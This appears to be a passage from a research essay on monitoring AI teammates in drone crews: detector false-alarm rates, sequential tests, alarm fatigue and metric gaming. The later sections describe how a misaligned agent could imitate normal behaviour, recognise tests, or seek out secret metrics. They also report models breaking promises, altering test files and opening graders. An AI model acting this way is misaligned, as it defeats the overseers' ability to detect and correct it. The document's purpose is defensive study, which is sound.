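The base rate of misaligned AI teammates is unknown. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitoring of tens of millions of internal coding runs produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest severity. Those agents worked on code, not in drone crews, but the figures suggest that one in 1,000 is not an especially low rate to assume.

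Showing that a detector had reached a false positive rate of 0.08 percent would also take a lot of data. By a common rule of thumb, if something never happens in n trials, its true rate is probably below 3/n. The detector would therefore have to monitor about 3,700 normal missions, or roughly 2,500 hours of flying, without a false alarm. The two drone experiments had only 52 missions without a planned failure (the first mission of each crew), and a detector with no false alarms in all 52 could still have a false positive rate of almost 6 percent. Teams made up only of AI agents are easier to test on this scale. Ma and colleagues, for example, simulated 5,200 escape-room runs.

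### Repeated flags

Requiring several flags before an accusation may reduce false alarms, but if the program counts total flags, an innocent agent that works for long enough will eventually reach any limit. Musaffar and colleagues tried requiring several flags with their tuned language model, which wrongly flagged 17.8 percent of benign rounds in the trivia game. At that rate, an innocent agent gets an average of 1.8 flags in ten rounds and 4.5 in 25.

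The table shows the chance that different rules accuse an innocent agent, assuming that errors in different rounds are independent.

| Rule | 10 rounds | 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Three flags in total | 26% | 85% |
| Four flags in total | 9% | 67% |
| Three flags in a row | 4% | 10% |
| Five flags in the last ten rounds | 2% | At most 12% |

Musaffar and colleagues report the best accuracy with a threshold of three, but describe the rule as requiring more flags than the threshold. If they applied it literally, the agent needed four flags. Their game had only ten benign rounds per team, so the result doesn't show what would happen to a helpful agent over a longer period.

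Rules based on a rate or a run of flags do much better because old errors stop counting, but they are somewhat slower. The harmful AI in the trivia game attacked in 69 percent of the later rounds. If the detector flags every attack and 17.8 percent of the other rounds, it takes about four rounds to accumulate three flags in total and about five and a half to get three in a row. These rules may also miss an agent that misbehaves only occasionally. An agent that attacks every third round gets three flags in a row only if the detector also wrongly flags the two rounds between attacks.

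The false alarms are unlikely to be completely independent. A habitually quiet team might look suspicious in every round, so the false alarms would keep falling on the same few teams.

### Weighing the evidence over time

A sequential test takes account of the rounds without flags as well. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes one for AI agents in use. The evidence against an agent starts at 1, and the program multiplies it after every round:

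- after a flag, by r/p₀
- after a round without a flag, by (1 − r)/(1 − p₀)

Here p₀ is the highest flag rate to expect from an innocent agent, and r is the rate to expect from a misbehaving one. With p₀ at 17.8 percent and r at 75 percent, a flag multiplies the evidence by 4.2, and a round without a flag multiplies it by 0.3. If the alarm goes off when the evidence reaches 20, the chance that an innocent agent ever sets it off is at most 1/20, or 5 percent, no matter how many rounds it works. Three flags in a row bring the evidence to 75, which sets off the alarm. Three flags and two rounds without a flag bring it to only 7.

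*E-valuator* (2025) uses sequential testing to predict whether an AI agent's run will end in a correct answer. It too keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole run within a limit the user chooses.

The 5 percent guarantee holds even if rounds aren't independent, as long as an innocent agent's chance of being flagged never rises above p₀, whatever happened earlier. A busy stretch that pushed the chance to 30 percent would break this condition. The operator could set p₀ to 30 percent to be safe, but each flag would then count for less, and reaching 20 would take four flags in a row instead of three.

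Occasional misbehavior is also hard to detect. If an agent attacks in one round out of five, the detector flags about 34 percent of its rounds, and a test designed for a rate of 75 percent would tend to treat the agent as innocent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance* averages the evidence over a range of values for r, which helps. But even a test designed for exactly 34 percent would need nearly 40 rounds on average, and the trivia game had only 25.

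Entropy is a continuous measure, so a cumulative-sum test suits it better. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on industrial quality control, gives the formula

C_i = max(0, C_{i−1} + y_i − k)

where y_i is how many standard deviations the latest value lies above the normal average, and k is usually half the size of the change the operator wants to detect. The alarm goes off when the sum C_i passes a threshold, h. If k is 0.5 and entropy stays one standard deviation above normal, the sum grows by 0.5 with each value. In normal conditions it keeps falling back towards zero. Small changes can therefore add up to an alarm even if no single value is remarkable.

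JMP, a maker of statistical software, compares this test with a simple chart that flags any single value more than three standard deviations from the average. The table below shows the average number of values before an alarm, with k at 0.5 and h at 5. The alarms in the top row are false.

| Change, in standard deviations | Simple threshold | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
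| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

A drone mission contains 20 separate two-minute windows. If their entropy values were independent, the cumulative-sum test would raise a false alarm about once every 23 missions. If one mission in 1,000 were misaligned, there would still be about 43 false alarms for each misaligned mission. In the drone experiment, the agent failures lasted seven minutes and the entropy effect was about half a standard deviation. The cumulative-sum test would take 38 windows, or 76 minutes, to detect a change of half a standard deviation, and the simple threshold would take more than five hours.

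Raising the threshold h makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses the method to decide when a language model can stop reasoning, gives a rule for setting h. If h is the natural logarithm of γ, the average time to a false alarm is at least γ steps. The rule applies to a version of the test that adds up the logarithms of the evidence. To make false alarms ten times rarer, an operator adds 2.3 to h. With a change of half a standard deviation, each two-minute window adds 0.125 to the sum on average, so the higher threshold delays detection by about 37 minutes.

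Another remedy is to compare each crew with its own past, which removes the stable differences between crews but also takes time. The average of 20 windows from one mission has a standard error of 0.22 standard deviations, nearly half the size of the effect the monitor is meant to detect. After five missions, the error is 0.1. Until then, the program either has no reliable baseline or has to use one from other crews. *A Methodological Framework to Study Change in Team Cognition* lists several ways to identify a change from a team's own data, including peaks in entropy, prediction errors, and tests that compare the data's distribution before and after a point in time. All of them still require someone to decide how large a change should trigger an alarm.

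### Innocent causes

A detector can also respond correctly to a real change that has nothing to do with misbehavior. In a surgical simulation described by Gorman and colleagues, DET fell when a fire broke out in the operating room, and the program's prediction error crossed its 99 percent limit. An alarm would have been justified, even though nobody on the team was misbehaving.

A heavy workload changes how good teams communicate. *Integrating teamwork, clinician occupational well-being and patient safety*, a review of research in hospitals, describes a study of anaesthesia teams in which high performers put more effort into managing tasks than low performers did when something unusual happened. A detector that flagged this extra effort would flag the better teams more often.

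New members can change the pattern too, as they did in the drone crews that returned with different partners. *Team communication patterns in emergency resuscitation* notes that people may join and leave a hospital team during a resuscitation without knowing each other's roles. Learning changes the pattern more gradually, for example as drone crews need to ask fewer questions. A software update can change an AI teammate's communication style overnight.

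An operator can allow for some of these causes by checking the staff roster, the number of targets or the date of the last update. But each allowance can also hide real misbehavior. For example, a program that ignores unusual messages for a day after every update will also ignore those from an agent that the update made misaligned.

Ordinary failures are the hardest cause to exclude, because they resemble misbehavior and may be far more common. In the ten-mission experiment, each crew had 18 display or agent failures and one hijacking. A perfect detector of disturbances would have raised 19 alarms per crew, only one of them for the hijacking.

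Suppose that out of 1,000 missions, one has a misaligned pilot and 200 have an honest failure. A detector that flags 81 percent of each kind and no normal missions would raise about 163 alarms. About one in 200 of those alarms would involve a misaligned pilot, and the rest would be honest failures.

An alarm could be a useful warning that a crew needs help even if it is nearly worthless as evidence against the AI. If the same detector also flags 22 percent of the 799 routine missions, 48 percent of its alarms indicate a real problem of some kind, but only one alarm in 418 indicates a misaligned pilot.

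### Alarm fatigue

False alarms take time to investigate, and they also affect how people respond to the next alarm. Hospitals have long had this problem. According to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, devices in adult intensive care produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, or one every 105 seconds, and more than 80 percent of alarms need no action. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites estimates that 80 to 99 percent of alarms are false or clinically insignificant, and describes staff who respond slowly, silence the devices or switch them off.

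In *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, nurses who said fewer than 30 percent of their alarms were unnecessary had an average fatigue score of 27.6. Those who said more than 70 percent averaged 35.4, about one standard deviation higher. The nurses were surveyed only once, so tired nurses may simply have remembered more of their alarms as unnecessary. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* reports that 93 percent of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

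By hospital standards, a detector that is right in one alarm out of 272 would be extremely poor, since more than 99.6 percent of its alarms would be false. People might be more patient with it than with a heart monitor because it would go off much less often. Axelsson doubts that this would help much. He expects security officers to learn to ignore alarms that are mostly false, even if there are few enough to investigate. He also mentions security lore that the best time to get past an electronic alarm system is during the day, when the guards are used to false alarms.

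People who supervise AI agents show a similar decline in attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which can ask its user to approve each command. The experiment replaced one ordinary request per session with a clearly dangerous one. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. But ordinary users also approve 97 percent of requests.

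A request for approval differs somewhat from an alarm, since most requests don't suggest that anything is wrong. But if people receiving alarms about a drone pilot were just as inattentive, a detector with a sensitivity of 81 percent would lead to action in only 11 percent of misaligned missions (0.81 × 0.136). After many false alarms, that figure could be as low as 4 percent.

Too much attention can also hurt a team's performance, as it did for the healthy teams in the simulated kitchen. A crew that questions its pilot after every alarm might lose points in the same way.

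### A cheap second check

An unreliable alarm can still be useful if it only triggers a second check that takes little effort. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies of waiting before responding, which are a similar compromise between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all.

Claude Code's automatic classifier works in two stages, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. A fast filter, deliberately quick to block, first gives a yes-or-no answer. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same information and reasons about it before deciding. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5 percent, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4 percent. But on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6 to 17 percent.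 With so few cases, the true share missed by the two stages could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about one in 92 alarms from the filter alone would be correct, compared with about one in six from the full system. The remaining false alarms cause little disruption, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task. The system stops and asks a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

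For a drone crew, the second check could be a program that compares the aircraft's heading with the flight plan, or a message asking the navigator to confirm the next waypoint. Suppose again that one mission in 1,000 is misaligned and that the first alarm has a sensitivity of 81 percent and a false positive rate of 22 percent. Suppose also that the second check recognises 90 percent of the misaligned missions that reach it. In 1,000 missions, the alarm would trigger about 221 checks, and the two stages together would catch an average of 0.729 misaligned missions. If c is the cost of a check and H is the harm that catching a misaligned pilot prevents, this arrangement is better than doing nothing when

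0.729H > 221c

or when H is more than about 303 times c. A one-minute check is worthwhile if catching a misaligned pilot saves at least five hours of work. A one-hour investigation would have to save about 300 hours.

But if the check is very cheap, the operator could run it on every mission and do without the alarm. That would catch 0.9 misaligned missions instead of 0.729, at the cost of 779 more checks. It is the better choice when

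0.171H > 779c

or when H is more than about 4,560 times c. The alarm is therefore useful when the harm is between about 300 and 4,560 times the cost of a check. Below that range the checks aren't worth running, and above it they are worth running every time.

The useful range shrinks as the alarm gets weaker, and an alarm that went off at random would have none. By the earlier estimate, an alarm based on entropy would catch about 40 percent of agent failures at a false positive rate of 22 percent. If it did as well with misaligned pilots, it would be useful only when the harm was between about 600 and 1,450 times the cost of a check.

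These calculations leave out the harm of accusing a loyal pilot. If the second check wrongly confirms 1 percent of the false alarms, about two loyal pilots per 1,000 missions would face an accusation, and one accusation in four would be correct. If it wrongly confirms 30 percent, the number of loyal pilots accused would rise to about 66, and only one accusation in 91 would be correct. The 30 percent rate could easily apply if the second check relied on the same evidence as the first, such as the same worried messages from the navigator. A check of the aircraft's instruments would be more independent.

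Many alarms confirmed by the instruments would still be honest failures, because a confused pilot can be just as far off course as a misaligned one. For some purposes, the cause doesn't matter. Anthropic lists four reasons why a coding agent might do something dangerous: excessive eagerness, an honest mistake, an attacker's instructions, and a goal of its own. Anthropic blocks the action in every case. A crew can likewise turn the drone around before knowing why it went off course.

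## Could an agent game the metrics?

The estimates of false alarms assume that a misaligned pilot behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring its crew. If it doesn't, a metric that works in an experiment may fail in use. An agent that knows the metric may imitate normal communication patterns, and an agent trained on the metric may learn to score well without intending to deceive. Designers or human teammates may also raise the score without improving the teamwork.

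### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put this more simply: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a crew's score M is the true quality of its teamwork, G, plus random noise, then choosing crews with high scores also selects for lucky noise. When both follow bell curves centred on zero, the expected quality of a crew with score M is

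expected G = M × var(G) / [var(G) + var(noise)]

For single events, the convoy system's ratings correlated with the experts' at about 0.4. If we treat the experts' ratings as the true quality, the fraction in this formula is 0.4², or 0.16. A crew that scored 10 points above average would then be only 1.6 points better than average.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a score outside the range in which the metric worked. Among ordinary crews, a higher DET may reflect a steadier routine, but a DET of 100 percent may mean only that everyone writes something every minute. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this variant harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behavior can change sharply with little or no warning.

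In causal Goodhart, the person who relies on the metric breaks its link with the goal by intervening. For example, raising students' grades doesn't teach them anything.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. It includes the "cobra effect", named after a story in which the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that optimizing a metric too hard can be useless or harmful, depending on how the gaps between the metric and the goal are distributed. Harm is more likely when very large gaps are relatively common. For a team monitor, the largest gaps would occur in crews that look healthy on the metrics while their pilot works against them.

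### Imitating a normal teammate

Trained experimenters have already imitated the ACT-R pilot in the drone simulator. Johnson and colleagues explain that the experimenters' script set when to write, what to write and how to choose a flight path. The experimenter could also stay in character while working against the crew. During the hijacking in the training experiment, for example, the pilot kept sending messages as if it were flying to the correct waypoint.

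These experiments show that someone who knows an agent's habits can reproduce whom it writes to, when, and about what. They don't show that the copy would have the same DET or entropy as the original, because the researchers wanted a pilot that failed on cue and weren't testing whether it could pass for the original. The ACT-R program was also fairly easy to copy, since it filled in templates.

A misaligned agent may not need to imitate a well-behaved one to avoid detection. Two AI pilots that run on the same language model but have different goals may already have the same writing habits and reply times. Both would match a baseline built from well-functioning crews until the misaligned pilot's goal affected the flight.

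Imitation can also limit the harm an agent does. If a metric measures real help, such as correct altitudes sent in time for a photograph, an agent has to keep helping to keep its score normal. It has to do much less if the metric is based only on who sends messages and when.

Detectors that use more of the record can still be vulnerable. Musaffar and colleagues concede that their language-model observer is not guaranteed to work against an adversary that optimizes against it, and they recommend using it alongside other safeguards. The AI in their trivia game had learned to manipulate the players' trust but had not trained against the observer, so the observer's accuracy of up to 82 percent does not show how well it would detect an agent that had.

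### Training on the metric

An agent can also learn to score well by accident. Johnson and colleagues measured crews by their anticipation ratio, the number of pushes divided by the number of pulls. Suppose developers reward an AI pilot for raising this ratio, and its crew starts with 40 pushes and 30 pulls, a ratio of 1.33. If the pilot stops asking ten of its questions, the ratio rises to 2, but the teamwork gets worse if the pilot needed the answers. Training reinforces whatever behavior happened to raise the ratio, even if the pilot has no information about the ratio itself.

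More capable models may learn a general strategy of working out what earns a high score from their grader, the process that evaluates their outputs. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. The run used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores it receives, and didn't include safety training.

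The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, even though using it would let the copy complete a coding task. The table shows how often the copies broke their promise.

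| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief about the grader roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking the promise, but multiplied the late version's by about 68. The late version also responded much more strongly than the early one in a test where it could falsify a report.

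Højmark and colleagues gave the model contrasting beliefs about what the grader and users like, because a model that learns only that the grader likes a certain coding style might adopt it on the assumption that users like it too. For such harmless style choices, the late version also sided with the grader more than the early version did, on average over 14 coding tests, although the evidence was mixed on two of the four main tests.

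Training that rewards cheating can have a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass coding tests by altering the test files. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its coding style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

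The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The grader in the documents scored code during training. Højmark and colleagues also count a monitor of a deployed agent as a grader, but they didn't test a monitor of team communication. Their results make it plausible that an agent would try to satisfy such a monitor, but they don't show how often.

A reward-seeking agent may want approval for its own sake or as a way to protect another goal, and the experiment can't show which. Either way, good behavior under a monitor is weak evidence of loyalty. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

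### Designers and human teammates

People can spoil a metric even if the AI is loyal. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, describes a British reading check that researchers developed to find children who needed help, but that soon became a way to grade teachers and schools. A team metric could be misused similarly if a company used it to compare crews or to choose between suppliers of AI pilots. Suppliers would then have a reason to adjust the timing of their pilots' messages, and crews to send messages that count as good teamwork.

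Communication can become more uniform without getting better. According to *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium*, navigators in an evaluation of the synthetic pilot received example messages and copied them. Their messages were more rigid than those of navigators in earlier experiments. This rigidity may be part of why crews did not improve over the missions, even those with a human pilot. Nobody was trying to raise a score, but scores would have risen on a metric that rewarded uniform messages.

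Manheim suggests requiring a minimum score instead of rewarding the highest one, since this weakens the incentive to game the metric. But a limit can become a target too. When regulators capped flight crews' working hours, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible.

### Teammates the agent doesn't control

A team metric may be hard for one agent to game because it also depends on the other members. A pilot can choose its own messages, but it can't write the navigator's questions or make the photographer answer on time.

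The training experiment shows that a pilot can still influence both of them. In the group with coordination training, the pilot waited 20 seconds instead of 60 before sending or requesting information, but only during the practice mission. These crews' higher anticipation ratio over the next five missions must therefore have come largely from the humans, who had learned to share information early.

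The size of this influence is uncertain because each group had only ten crews. Johnson and colleagues also found in an earlier paper on this training that the extra pushing seemed to fade over time. The pilot was encouraging people to do something useful, and getting them to ignore a wrong heading may be harder. However, 13 of the 22 crews in the ten-mission experiment never reported the hijacking.

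This reply also assumes that the teammates are independent of the agent. In a team of copies of one language model, a flaw in one copy may be in all of them, including those supposed to complain.

### Physical outcomes

An AI pilot can send normal messages while flying to the wrong place, but it has to move the aircraft to get there. Measures tied to the flight should therefore be harder to fake than the timing of messages. This fits the finding by Grimm and colleagues that the timing of changes in the vehicle layer, but not in the communication layer, was related to whether crews overcame the hijacking.

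But the person playing the pilot wasn't trying to keep the vehicle's entropy normal. A comparison with the flight plan would be much harder to game than entropy, provided the pilot doesn't control the instruments.

Even accurate instruments can't reveal a goal that hasn't affected the flight yet. They are also less useful when the work has no clear physical result. If an AI teammate gives advice or writes reports, someone has to judge whether the work is good, and the agent may learn to please that judge instead of doing the work well.

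### Unannounced disturbances

An operator could cause a disturbance on purpose, such as a blank screen, and see how the team responds. This would make it harder for an agent to rely on a memorized routine. It would also solve a problem with the relaxation times, because the operator would know exactly when the disturbance began.

The training experiment gives this idea some support. Crews with coordination training had the best anticipation ratio, but they did no better than the others when equipment failed, for example when the photographer's display lost its flight information. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the training taught a narrow set of routine exchanges and didn't make crews more flexible. The equipment failures may have exposed a weakness that the ratio didn't show, although groups of ten may have been too small to reveal a real difference.

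However, a flexible agent isn't necessarily loyal to the team. A capable misaligned pilot could deal with a blank screen very well, and would have good reason to. The disturbance would expose the pilot's goal only if it brought that goal into conflict with the team's, which is hard to arrange when nobody knows what the pilot's goal is.

The agent may also recognise that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models, including GPT-5.5, that recognised a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and sided with the user. These examples are hand-picked, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

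Suppose a misaligned agent recognises 80 percent of tests and behaves well in them, and that half of the remaining tests expose it. Each test then has a 10 percent chance of exposing the agent. An operator would need 22 independent tests for a 90 percent chance of exposing it, and no number of tests would be enough if the agent recognised all of them.

The drone experiments can't settle how well such tests would work, because they tested how people respond to surprises, not how an AI does.

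### Metrics kept out of training

If developers never reward an agent for its score on a metric, training is less likely to weaken the correlation between the score and good teamwork. Manheim recommends keeping a metric secret, choosing parts of it at random, deciding some of its details only after the work is done, and using several metrics at once.

Secret metrics tend to become known as people work out what earns rewards. An AI agent may also look for them directly. In tests built to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 versions searched for or opened the grading program in up to a third of runs. A secret metric therefore has to be stored where the agent can't reach it. Choosing the metric randomly or late doesn't depend on secrecy in the same way, but it gives little protection against an agent that behaves normally by every measure the operator might choose.

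Using several metrics helps only if they have different weaknesses. Suppose two detectors each miss 19 percent of misaligned pilots, as the convoy system missed 19 percent of critical events. If their misses are independent, only 3.6 percent of these pilots escape both detectors. If they miss the same pilots, 19 percent still do. Adding a detector also adds false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 22 percent of normal cases and their errors are independent, at least one of the two would flag 39 percent of normal cases.

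Developers can also make a metric less useful for monitoring by selecting pilots with it, even if they never use it as a reward. Suppose they screen 100 candidate pilots, 10 of them misaligned, with a detector that has the convoy system's error rates. They reject about 8 of the misaligned pilots and 20 of the loyal ones, which reduces the misaligned share from 10 percent to about 2.6 percent. This helps, but the remaining misaligned pilots are the ones the detector missed. If it would miss the same pilots again, using it during missions will catch none of them. To avoid this, developers would have to reserve one metric for monitoring and never use it to choose between pilots or decide when to retrain one.

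Manheim supports these precautions with reasoning and with examples from schools, companies and public policy. These are good grounds for keeping a metric out of training, but Manheim doesn't estimate how much longer the metric would then remain useful for monitoring an AI agent.
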